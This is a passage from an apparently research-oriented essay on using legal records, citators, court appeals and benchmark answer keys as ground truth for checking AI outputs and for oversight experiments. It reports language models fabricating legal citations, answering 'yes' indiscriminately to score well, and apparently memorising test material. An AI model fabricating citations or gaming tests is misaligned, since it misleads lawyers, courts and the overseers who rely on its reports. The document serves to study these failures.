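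AI models also influence citation counts. Zhao and colleagues found that when a fabricated reference names a real scholar, that scholar tends to have many publications and citations already. Papers containing fabricated references also tend to cite prominent authors in their real references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which about 90% of the real papers that GPT-4o suggested were among the most-cited tenth of their field. As more researchers let models choose their references, a model trained on citation counts will increasingly learn which papers other models tend to choose.

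## Court decisions, precedent and legal citations

Lawyers cite court decisions much as scholars cite papers, but a decision can also bind later courts. Anyone who relies on a decision has to know whether later courts followed or rejected it, and legal publishers have employed editors to track this since the nineteenth century. These editors record why one decision cites another, information that citation graphs of papers usually lack.

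### How the American record works

The US federal courts have three levels. The 94 district courts hold trials, 13 courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court has the last word. Each level has its own series of published volumes, or reporter: the *Federal Supplement* for district courts, the *Federal Reporter* for courts of appeals and the *U.S. Reports* for the Supreme Court. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, explain the citation format with this example:

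> Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series. The relevant passage is on page 767, a page reference lawyers call a pincite. The Tenth Circuit, one of the federal courts of appeals, decided the case in 1993. A program can check each part of the citation separately, but all the parts must belong to the same case.

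A decision is binding precedent for the courts below the one that made it. Federal trial judges in Denver have to follow the Tenth Circuit, while those in Boston are under a different court of appeals and may disagree with the Tenth Circuit. A district court's decision doesn't bind other judges.

A higher court can reverse a decision on appeal, which changes the outcome of that case, or vacate it, which cancels the judgment. Overruling happens in a later case, usually between different parties, when a court declares that an earlier decision is no longer precedent. The original parties keep their result. None of these actions changes the text of the old opinion, so a reader who has only that opinion can't tell that any of them happened. One brief in Liu's collection cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a 2004 decision, and notes that the court vacated the judgment on rehearing.

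Lawyers use a citator to check how later courts have treated a case. Editors at Shepard's, the best-known citator, give later citations a treatment code, such as "followed", "overruled" or "distinguished" (the later court found the earlier case different enough not to apply). The codes are editors' readings of what courts wrote, and editors disagree. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, reports that an earlier academic comparison of commercial products found frequent disagreement about how cases treat one another, along with "egregious errors".

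### When a case is good law

Lawyers call a decision "good law" if courts still have to follow it. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury choosing between death and a lesser sentence may not hear how the murder affected the victim's family. In *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), it extended the rule to prosecutors' remarks about the victim, and in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) it overruled both decisions. The statement "*Booth* is good law", which was true in 1990, was therefore mostly false by 1992.

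*Payne* overruled most of *Booth* but left in place its ban on relatives telling the jury what sentence they wanted. Oklahoma's highest criminal court assumed that *Payne* had overruled all of *Booth*, and the Supreme Court corrected it in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* in 2016. A checker that stored a single "overruled" mark for *Booth* would have made the same mistake.

The correct answer to a legal question can also depend on where it is asked. In June 2014 the Tenth Circuit struck down Utah's ban on same-sex marriage, and that November the Sixth Circuit upheld the bans in Ohio and three other states. Until the Supreme Court reversed the Sixth Circuit in June 2015, federal trial judges had to treat such bans as constitutional in Ohio and unconstitutional in Utah.

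To check whether a case is good law, a program needs the decision, the point of law, the court that has to apply it and the date. Datasets for AI research rarely contain all four.

A program without a citator can try to find the overruling in the later opinion. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on the full text of 236 Supreme Court decisions that overruled earlier ones. The list comes from the Constitution Annotated, which includes a decision only if a majority of the justices explicitly said that they were overruling a precedent. OpenAI's GPT-5 named every overruled case for 71% of the decisions, including 82% of those since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 correctly answered yes 75% of the time and wrongly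 answered no in 55 cases. The right answer was always yes, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

These results seem at odds with an advertisement, discussed by Guha and colleagues, in which the legal technology company Paxton AI announced more than 94% accuracy at classifying how one case treats another. The benchmark behind that figure tests whether a system can tell if a sentence overrules an earlier case, and programs that only count words get nearly all of it right. The median opinion in Zhang's set is 17,607 words long and mentions many cases it does not overrule, so a system must work out which cases the word "overrule" applies to, which is harder than recognising the word.

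### Fourteen questions about a case

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Legal Fictions* how much of the legal record can serve as an answer key. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts, spread across years and places, and wrote fourteen questions, ordered by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Scored against the record | No recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
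| Low | Does the case exist? Which court decided it? What is its citation? Who wrote the majority opinion? | |
| Moderate | Did the court affirm or reverse? Quote the opinion. Name a case that it cites. In what year did the Court overrule it? | |
| High | Do these two cases agree? | The facts, the procedural posture, the later history, the core legal question and the central holding |

For nine of the questions, Dahl and colleagues scored the answers against tables of facts about the cases (metadata), which they assembled from five sources, including Shepard's. For the other five, they could only look for contradictions between a model's own answers, which gives a minimum error rate. The nine make a clever test because the models had probably trained on the opinions, which are in the public domain, but not on the tables, and so could not have memorised the answer key. The key also took little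 work to assemble because other people had already compiled the data.

Dahl and colleagues asked four models more than 800,000 questions. On the questions with a recorded answer, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The models did worst on district court cases and on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions, and best on the most prominent cases. These models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but researchers could still use the questions to grade a current model or an overseer.

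The question about agreement is the most interesting for oversight because it comes closest to testing legal understanding while still having a recorded answer. Dahl and colleagues took pairs of Supreme Court cases from Shepard's, discarded those with neutral or ambiguous codes, and sorted the rest into 2,839 pairs that agree and 2,161 that disagree. The models were wrong about half the time, while always answering "agree" would have been wrong only 43% of the time. Reducing an editor's code to one word removes information, because a later court can accept a precedent's rule and still find that it doesn't apply to the facts.

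A model can score well on some of the other questions through bad habits. Every case in the existence question is real, so "yes" is always correct, and the models tended to say yes to everything. When Dahl and colleagues asked when the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it never overruled, or what a judge had written in a dissent that did not exist, Llama 2 was the best at rejecting the false premise, but it often did so by denying that the case or the judge existed. An experimenter needs both true and false items for each question, and has to check why an answer is right.

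### Fabricated citations in court filings

Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, submitted by lawyers and people representing themselves. To test whether newer models fabricate less, they gave eight generations of ChatGPT models, from late 2023 to late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble. They checked over 8,000 citations in CourtListener, a free non-profit database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the case at the cited volume and page.

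The fabrication rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so there are more to check. Liu and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while later models cite less familiar ones. This can't fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and one of them had the lowest fabrication rate.

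Models find it much harder to recall the right case from memory than to avoid inventing one. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal problems drawn from 1,000 real opinions and asked them to name, without looking anything up, the cases that the court had cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100. The test is severe, because a real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it. Chen and colleagues conclude that checking citations is easier than producing them, because scores on the checking tasks were between 40 and 96. But in one of those tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 91 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70, so it is doubtful that the task measures legal knowledge.

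### Checking a brief against a database

Liu and colleagues also built a test for checkers, called LePhantomCite, from 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting became common, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts come from Dahl's study and are AI-written summaries of what a case decided. They checked all 300 summaries in Westlaw and found that 42 were correct.

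They tested five models as agents that could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions, with up to 30 steps for each excerpt. GPT-5 did best. In the version of the paper from May 2026, its recall, the share of errors it found, was 82.8%. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 47.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 60.5%. In a revision the next month, Liu and colleagues report a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%, which implies that precision fell to about 41%. The table compares recall for the five types of error. A dash means that the revision's main text gives no figure.

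| Type of error | Example of the change | GPT-5, May | GPT-5, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 133 S. Ct. 1017 → 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100% | – |
| Name belongs to another case | *Cinel v. Connick* → *Boone v. Vinson* | 97.1% | – |
| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 → at 511 | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | "falls within" → "resides within" | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Case misrepresented | The brief's account of the ruling, rewritten to be false | 84.0% | 83.2% |

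GPT-5 was far better at noticing that a brief misrepresented a whole decision than at checking a detail as simple as a page number. The official page breaks come from publishers' editions, and for many cases only Westlaw and its rival LexisNexis have them. The agent could read the opinion on CourtListener but could not see where page 514 began. How hard a claim is to check therefore depends on who owns the relevant part of the record as well as on how much the claim asserts.

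CourtListener also lacks many cases and doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law. Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues first collected, 2,854 returned no result there, mostly because they used Westlaw's or LexisNexis's own numbering. LePhantomCite's test set has 129 such citations, all of them correct. Qwen3.5 flagged 65.9% of them as fabricated, and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 did better because it checked other sources. For "1996 WL 451054", for instance, it searched the web and found a court document in a law school's archive with the same number and case name.

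Liu and colleagues planted errors only in citations that CourtListener contained, because they could not expect an agent to check the others. This is fair to the agents but makes the test easier in one respect. In a real filing they describe, a lawyer gave a Westlaw number that belonged to another case, and LePhantomCite provides little evidence of how well an agent would catch such an error.

Cost is also part of the problem. The US federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a query. In Canada, one free database covers all the courts, with nearly complete coverage since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal has remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search. The same checker would probably give fewer false flags there.

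Some of GPT-5's apparent false positives were real mistakes by the people who wrote the briefs, such as misspelling *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe" and citing volume 587 of the *U.S. Reports* instead of 567. Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key after finding more than ten such errors. They had chosen briefs to the courts of appeals because they expected careful work, but even these briefs needed checking before they could serve as ground truth.

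### From a real citation to a supporting one

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that would not be caught by looking up whether the authority exists.

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong conclusions from bad citations. It tested several AI systems on 185 legal questions, each with eight retrieved passages, and scored the answers twice. The lenient score required the right conclusion. The strict score also required every citation to point to one of the passages the system had received. A plain prompt scored 57.3% on the lenient measure and 38.4% on the strict one. The GANDR method, which makes the model write in a fixed order of conclusion, rule, explanation, application and conclusion,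 scored 71.9% and 70.8%.

Even the strict score doesn't test whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it. GANDR checks this with a second AI component, the Critic, which receives the question, the passages and the finished answer but not the reasoning behind it. The Critic splits the answer into single claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. In one example, the answer includes the claim that a marketing agreement does not address who owns intellectual property, and cites clause 9. The Critic labels this claim unsupported because clause 9 is about sharing revenue. But no clause could have supported it, because the claim is about what the agreement leaves out. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that claims of absence need separate treatment.

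Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts. Qian and colleagues scored the Critic on the 131 claims that both annotators labelled the same way. It detected claims with something wrong with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.84. It was much worse at identifying the problem, and matched the annotators' label only 45.8% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the annotators was 0.28, compared with 0.85 between the two annotators.

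The F1 of 0.84 is only slightly above the score for a program that flags everything. Qian and colleagues drew equal numbers of claims from the Critic's four labels, three of which are complaints. The published rates imply that the annotators found fault with 88 of the 131 claims, so flagging every claim would have scored 0.80. The rates also imply that 11 of the 35 claims the Critic passed had something wrong with them. The annotators were collaborators on the project, and they saw only the claims that the Critic had extracted, so the count excludes any claims it failed to extract.

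Acting on the Critic's verdicts made the answers less accurate. GANDR normally accepts an answer if its format is right, regardless of the Critic's verdict on its content. When Qian and colleagues instead accepted an answer only if the Critic approved 95% of its claims, the system kept rewriting its answers, and strict accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. A check that helps direct a reader's attention may still be too unreliable to control a system's output.

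### Everyday claims about the law

Claims in ordinary language are harder to match with a decision. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) gives the example "The Supreme Court banned school prayer". The supporting decision is narrower, holding that state officials may not compose an official prayer. CaseFacts has 6,294 claims about Supreme Court law. A claim is supported if it follows from a valid decision, refuted if it contradicts one, and overruled if it rests on a decision the Court has since abandoned.

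GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 68.4% of the test claims, compared with the 56% it would have scored by answering "supported" every time. It scored only 0.309 out of 1 for naming the decisions behind the verdict, although the prompt listed all 3,299 candidate cases. Web search lowered both scores. Putta and colleagues attribute this partly to loosely related results and partly to cases outside their list, which earned no credit even if they were relevant.

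The labels have weaknesses of their own, because language models wrote the claims from expert summaries of the cases. To find overrulings, Putta and colleagues had a model look for contradictions between claims from different cases, then checked whether the later case had an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded". But that outcome describes what the Supreme Court did to the lower court's judgment, and doesn't show that the Court overruled one of its own precedents. When two people reviewed a sample, they accepted about 92% of the supported claims and 75% of the overruled ones. The training set, which has 457 overruled claims, had no such review.

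After a citation, a judge often adds a note in parentheses saying what the case supports, such as "(holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store)". CaseHOLD, a dataset from 2021, hides these notes, and the task is to choose which of five holdings belongs in the gap. The correct answer is the court's own statement of why it cited the case, so no one has to hire annotators to label this. It still reflects one court's reading, and another court might describe the same precedent differently.

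Demir used CaseHOLD to test more recent models in October 2026. He added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions, and in 1,670 of them he replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 88.2% on the original questions, picked a wrong ruling in 38% of the altered questions. The other five text-generating models made this error more often, with GPT-4o mini the highest at 86%. These were mostly small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the strongest systems may make this error less often.

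Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong ruling in 30% of the altered questions, but it also chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations halved. This left more questions for a person to look up, but most lawyers would presumably prefer that to a false citation in a filing.

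### Appeals as a form of oversight

Unlike a chemical database, the court hierarchy provides a second decision on the same question by a body with the power to replace the first. On appeal, the losing side points out what it thinks the trial judge got wrong, the other side replies, and a panel of judges examines those points rather than repeating the trial. This resembles debate, in which an opponent directs the overseer to the flaws in an answer. The public files of an appeal can include the original reasoning, the criticism, the defence and a verdict, which is close to what an oversight experiment needs.

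A reversal settles that the first court was wrong for the purposes of the case, but it does not by itself establish that for a researcher who uses it as a label. A higher court has the authority to overrule a lower one, which is different from being right more often. Justice Robert Jackson made this point about the Supreme Court in 1953, writing that its members are "infallible only because we are final".

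A higher court can also overturn a judgment in which the lower court followed the law as it stood. The court of appeals in Washington applied *Chevron*, as it was bound to do, and ruled against a group of herring fishermen. The Supreme Court then overruled *Chevron* in their case and vacated the judgment. A dataset of appeal outcomes would record this as a failure by the lower court.

An affirmed decision is not necessarily right. Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, but they accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong, leave many procedural rulings to the judge's discretion, and overlook errors that made no difference to the result. Mixed outcomes are also common, and Dahl and colleagues had to leave them out of their question about whether a court affirmed or reversed.

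The cases that reach a higher court are also unrepresentative. Someone has to lose, believe that an appeal could succeed and be able to pay for it. Many disputes settle first, and US prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that the losers appeal half of the wrong decisions and a tenth of the right ones. The appeals court then reviews 50 wrong decisions and 90 right ones. About 36% of the decisions it reviews are wrong, compared with 10% of all decisions, and it never sees the other 50 wrong ones. An experimenter who estimated trial judges' error rate from appealed cases would be far off, even if the appeals court never made a mistake. The Supreme Court adds another filter because it chooses most of its cases and accepts only a tiny share of petitions.

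Some litigants choose cases to change the law. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) models precedents as labelled data points and the high court's current view as a function f* that assigns labels. Earlier courts with different views may have labelled some of the points. The present court can discard a precedent that conflicts with f*, but only while deciding a new case, so a litigant who dislikes a precedent has to find a case that requires the court to reconsider it. In this model, if nobody brings such a case, an old label can survive for years after the court has stopped agreeing with it. A precedent's survival is therefore weak evidence that the present court would decide the question the same way.

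Researchers can still use appeals if they ask whether the court of appeals reversed a ruling, which has a definite answer in the record even if there is none to whether the trial judge was wrong. They could give overseers the ruling and both sides' arguments and ask them to predict the outcome. Restricting the cases to questions of law would remove the effect of deference to the trial judge, and leaving out cases in which the law changed during the appeal would avoid penalising overseers for following the old rule. The cases would still be disputes that somebody thought worth appealing, which are likely to be closer than most.

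## How gaps and errors in a record distort the score

A checker gives wrong verdicts when its record lacks a true entry or contains a false one. Missing entries alone can make a score meaningless. Ovcharov showed this in Ukrainian law by scoring the same AI answers against two versions of one record. The models seemed to have invented up to 21% of their citations when checked against the less complete version, but at most about 1% when checked against the other.

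### The same answers, scored twice

Four commercial models each answered the same 100 legal questions. The score of an answer r against a record G is the share of its citations that the record contains:

CG(r, G) = (citations in r that are in G) ÷ (all citations in r)

Ovcharov averaged this over each model's answers, leaving out those with no citation. Only the record changed between his two scorings. The sparse version, from May 2026, drew on about 33,000 court decisions and contained about 467,000 statute citations. The dense version, which he rebuilt from the same court register ten weeks later, drew on 58 million decisions and contained 331 million citations.

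| Model | Score, sparse | Score, dense | Citations | Not found, sparse | Not found, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 483 | 129 | 1 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 424 | 90 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 386 | 87 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 361 | 80 | 1 |

Ovcharov published the sparse results first and read them as a hallucination rate. The rate they suggested, 15–21%, seemed plausible because an earlier study of legal AI tools had found false citations in 17–33% of responses. The differences between areas of law also seemed to make sense. For example, every model scored 1.00 on military law on the dense record, but models did badly on the sparse one. The obvious explanation for the low scores had been that courts had not yet cited the new wartime statutes.

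To find out which version was right, Ovcharov looked up rejected citations in a separate register of legislation. He traced 54 that had been rejected using the sparse record, and all of them were real. They came from LEX Chat, his own company's system, not from the four models in the table. They included Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, the entire chapter on liability for customs offences.

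That audit doesn't directly show how many of the four models' rejected citations were real. But the dense record contains at least 382 of the 386 citations that were rejected when checked against the sparse record. Of the four that were also rejected when checked against the dense record, at least two were invented. A few more invented citations may have passed, because the dense record also contains errors. It lists articles of the Constitution numbered above 161, which is the last article.

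### Why rarely cited articles go missing

Ovcharov models the sparse record as a random sample of the citations in the dense one. If each citation has a probability p of entering the sample, and courts have cited an article k times, then

Pr(present) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because the article is absent only if the sample misses all k citations. Dividing 467,000 by 331 million gives p ≈ 0.0014. An article that courts have cited 100 times then has about a 13% chance of appearing in the record. With 1,000 citations the chance is 75%, and with 5,000 it is above 99.9%. A model therefore scores well on the sparse record by citing popular articles, whether or not it is more accurate.

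This model predicts the four sparse scores to within 0.018 on average, although its only setting is the size of the sparse record. Real collection is less random, because a single decision brings in several citations at once and a program may work through the register by court or by year. Ovcharov has not tried either kind of sampling.

In the same simulation, the record needed about 9.6 million citations, twenty times as many as the sparse version had, for all four models to come within 0.05 of their scores on the full record. Coming within 0.02 took 54 million. Those thresholds apply only to this record, but rarely cited items will be the first to go missing from any record built by collecting mentions.

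### Why the models could not be ranked

Haiku came first on the sparse record and third on the dense one, while Nova Pro went from third to first. To test whether either ranking was reliable, Ovcharov drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputed the scores. He repeated this 5,000 times. Two models count as separable if the difference between their scores keeps the same sign in 95% of the draws. None of the six pairs was separable at any record size he tested.

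On a sparse record, scores vary too much from one answer to the next. A single gap can take an answer with one citation from 1 to 0, while an answer with ten citations loses only a tenth. The method of averaging also changes the ranking. Haiku has the best average per answer, but when all citations are pooled, it has the largest share rejected of the four, at 27%.

On the dense record, each model had exactly one rejected citation, so the scores differ only because of how many other citations appeared in the answer with the rejected one. The published averages imply that Nova Lite's rejected citation was the only citation in its answer, so that answer scored 0 and Nova Lite ranked last. A random draw of 100 questions leaves out any particular question 37% of the time, and a model gets a perfect score whenever the draw leaves out the question with its rejected citation.

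Ovcharov acknowledges that a much larger set of questions might reveal real differences between the models. But using a fuller record to fix false flags also removes most of the variation that seemed to tell the models apart. The check then detects invented article numbers well but misses the more common legal errors, such as citing a real article for something it does not say.

### When the system and the checker share a source

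LEX Chat scored highest on both versions, at 0.873 and 1.000, but it searches the same collection of decisions that Ovcharov used to build the record. An article it takes from one of those decisions is likely to be in the record too, while a model that cites an equally real article from memory may lose a point if the record lacks it. An unknown part of LEX Chat's lead therefore comes from sharing a source with the record.

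A shared source can also hide errors. If a court decision misprints an article number and LEX Chat copies it, the wrong number will match a record built from the same decision. LEX Chat gave no citation in 21 of its 100 answers, compared with six to nine for the other systems, and its average excludes those 21 answers.

Including such a system can also distort conclusions about the others. Among the four independent models, those that cited more also scored higher on the sparse record, with a correlation of 0.96. Adding LEX Chat changed the correlation to −0.12, and Ovcharov originally reported that figure as if it described the independent models alone. With so few systems, neither correlation is strong evidence.

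### The flagged share in general

The same problem arises with any checker that treats a missing entry as an invention. Let h be the true share of fabricated citations and c the coverage, here the share of the real citations that the record contains. Suppose that the checker flags every fabrication. It then also flags the real citations that the record lacks, which are a share 1 − c of the real ones, so the total flagged share is

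F = h + (1 − h)(1 − c)

If 0.5% of citations are fabricated (h) and the checker finds 83% of the real ones in the record (c), it flags 17.4% of all citations, and only about 3% of its flags are right. Reporting the flagged share as the fabrication rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about 35.

In principle one can correct for this. The formula simplifies to F = 1 − c(1 − h), which gives

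h = 1 − (1 − F) ÷ c

The trouble is that the result depends heavily on c. Here is what the correction gives for the same flagged share of 17.4% if the experimenter's estimate of coverage is slightly off:

| Assumed coverage | Estimated fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 82% | −0.7% |
| 83% (correct) | 0.5% |
| 84% | 1.7% |
| 85% | 2.8% |

An error of one percentage point in coverage moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, more than twice the rate being estimated. The flagged share also varies by chance. With 1,654 citations, the number Ovcharov's four models produced, its standard error is about 0.9 points even if the citations are independent.

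Coverage is also hard to estimate, because c has to describe the citations a particular model makes. The sparse record had 21,736 articles of the legal codes and the dense one 27,601, which suggests 79% coverage. That figure for the whole record would have been badly wrong for Nova Pro on family law, where its answers averaged 0.46 on the sparse record and 1.00 on the dense one.

The assumption that the checker catches every fabrication can also be wrong, because an invented citation may happen to match a real article. If the checker caught only half of the fabrications in the example, the correction would give 0.2% instead of 0.5%.

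It is usually better to check a random sample of flags by hand and multiply the flagged share by the proportion of those flags that are right. This avoids estimating coverage, though it still misses fabrications that the checker passed. It also takes a lot of work when few flags are right. If only 3% are right, someone would have to look up about 33 flagged citations to find one fabrication. For half of the flags to be right when h is 0.5%, the record could be missing at most about one in 200 real citations.

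### When the reference answer is wrong

Fuller coverage doesn't help if the entries are wrong. The best evidence on wrong entries comes from answer keys that experts wrote for AI tests. The most closely examined of these is the key to Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation that trained ether0, audited the biology and chemistry questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers according to the published literature, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

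The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised the exam, responded in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In their review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough, which is closer to FutureHouse's method and result. The organisers argue that a lone reviewer can miss something important, such as a decades-old paper that justifies the answer. The dispute is therefore partly about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. The organisers put the disagreement rate for the whole public exam at 15.4%, which is still high for an answer key.

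How the organisers chose questions made wrong answer keys more common. They kept a short-answer question only if every AI model they tried got it wrong, which also favours questions with wrong keys, and they did not expect reviewers to verify the full solution. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter then keeps all 50 bad questions but only 190 good ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

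In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the exam. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 1, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical rate. On the questions whose wording or answer they repaired, seven models scored 30 to 40 points higher than before. Although experts made the final decisions, the team also consulted AI models' answers, so some of the new keys may lean towards what models tend to answer.

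Having a program compute the answers does not always help either. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of 300 tax problems with reference answers computed this way. The models' instructions included a rule that one line of the tax form cannot fall below zero, but the program that produced the final answers left it out. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

### Why better models make wrong keys matter more

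Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, and a model never matches any of them. As the model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but it is still marked wrong on that 5% of questions, even when it answers them correctly.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Measured score | Share of apparent failures caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
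| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

Ansari and colleagues examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. A common fault in such tests is a missing convention. One problem from another physics test did not specify which of two standard ways of writing a quantity to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

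GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% on the full set of 202 questions to 78.7% after the auditors removed the 86 faulty ones. This comparison somewhat favours the model because the auditors did not look for questions where the model had matched a wrong answer key, so any such question still counts as a success. They could also see the model's answers, and a persuasive wrong answer might have influenced them.

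Errors in an answer key also become harder to identify as models improve. While a model is weaker than the person who wrote the key, a disagreement nearly always means that the model is wrong, and the author can mark it without much thought. Once the model is stronger, someone has to investigate each disagreement from scratch, and the author may no longer be the best person to do it. Chandra and colleagues had this problem with their physics questions, where specialists had to correct their own solutions. Even GPT-6 Astra's single remaining failure with web search is debatable, because Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

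Some institutional records are less exposed to this problem. Even a very capable model cannot be more accurate than the Supreme Court about whether the Court has overruled *Chevron*. But a model could correctly report an overruling that a citator's editors had missed, and a checker that relied on the citator would mark the answer wrong.

### Frozen copies and second sources

Keeping a dated copy of the record takes little effort and lets researchers investigate a strange score later. Ovcharov's sparse record is gone, but he has released the dense record's list of articles, the answers, and the scoring code, so anyone can repeat that half of the experiment. A copy would also have exposed a mistake in the first version of his paper, which described a record of 502 million citations although the checker had used only 467,000. He now recommends publishing the record's size and collection date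 with every score, and not comparing scores from different copies.

A frozen copy of a record preserves its errors and goes out of date. If a court overrules a case a week after the copy is made, the old answer will be wrongly scored as correct unless the question specifies a date. A commercial database's licence may also prevent an experimenter from publishing the copy.

Checking a second record can confirm many real citations that the first one lacks. If two records each cover 83% of real citations and their gaps are unrelated, together they cover about 97%. If 0.5% of citations are fabricated, adding the second record cuts the share of citations flagged from 17.4% to 3.4%. The share of flags that are correct rises from 3% to 15%, so most flags are still wrong.

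However, the gaps in two databases are often related, because both may copy from the same papers or lack old and obscure items. The second database then adds little. Using two sources also gives an invented item two chances to match a bad entry. And a second source may not settle whether an item is real, as Ovcharov found with the article of the Labour Code that was missing from both his record and the register of legislation.

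### Leaving questions unresolved

For cases like that one, a checker can return "unknown". Zhai and colleagues did something similar with Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 questions, repaired 1,143, and labeled the other 689 uncertain. For each uncertain question, they recorded what was in doubt and what kind of expert could resolve it.

Excluding the uncertain questions avoids penalising a model for questions that nobody can settle, but it removes more than a quarter of the exam, and some subjects lose more than others. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers most reliably. Doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities were mostly classed as uncertain. A score on the remaining questions therefore describes the model's performance in the subjects that are easiest to check.

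When a record is sparse, a checker that returns "unknown" for missing items can leave hardly any result to report. If Ovcharov's checker had returned "unknown" for every citation missing from the record, he could have concluded only that the four models had invented somewhere between 0% and 23% of their citations. That would have been honest, and readers would have seen at once that the record was too small.

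### Answers learned in training

A model may also give the recorded answer because that answer was in its training data. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for detecting this, and the physics benchmark *PHYRD* (2026) is meant to receive dated additions from newly published research. Many of the 50 unpublished physics problems depend on detailed formulas from papers, yet GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of them without web search, only three fewer than with it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that models have memorised much of the physics literature. A model may therefore have memorised the method for solving an unpublished problem even if the answer was not in its training data.

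Wrong entries can help detect memorisation. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) applies this to speech recognition, where tests compare a model's transcript of a recording with a reference transcript. A panel of independent models unanimously flagged 1,113 likely errors in the reference transcripts of 745 recordings. A model that reproduces such an error, instead of what the speaker said, has probably learned the test. An experimenter could use a known misprint in a database the same way, provided the model cannot look up the entry during the test.

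Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions to CritPt, one of the physics tests they audited, so their physicists had to derive their own. Releasing Humanity's Last Exam publicly let outsiders report mistakes in it but also gave model developers access to the questions.

Courts and journals continually issue new decisions and retractions, so an experimenter can ask about one that is more recent than the model's training data, and the model cannot answer from memory. But editors and indexers take time to process new material, so the most recent decisions and retractions are also the most likely to be missing from the record.

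## Oversight experiments that hide the record from the overseer

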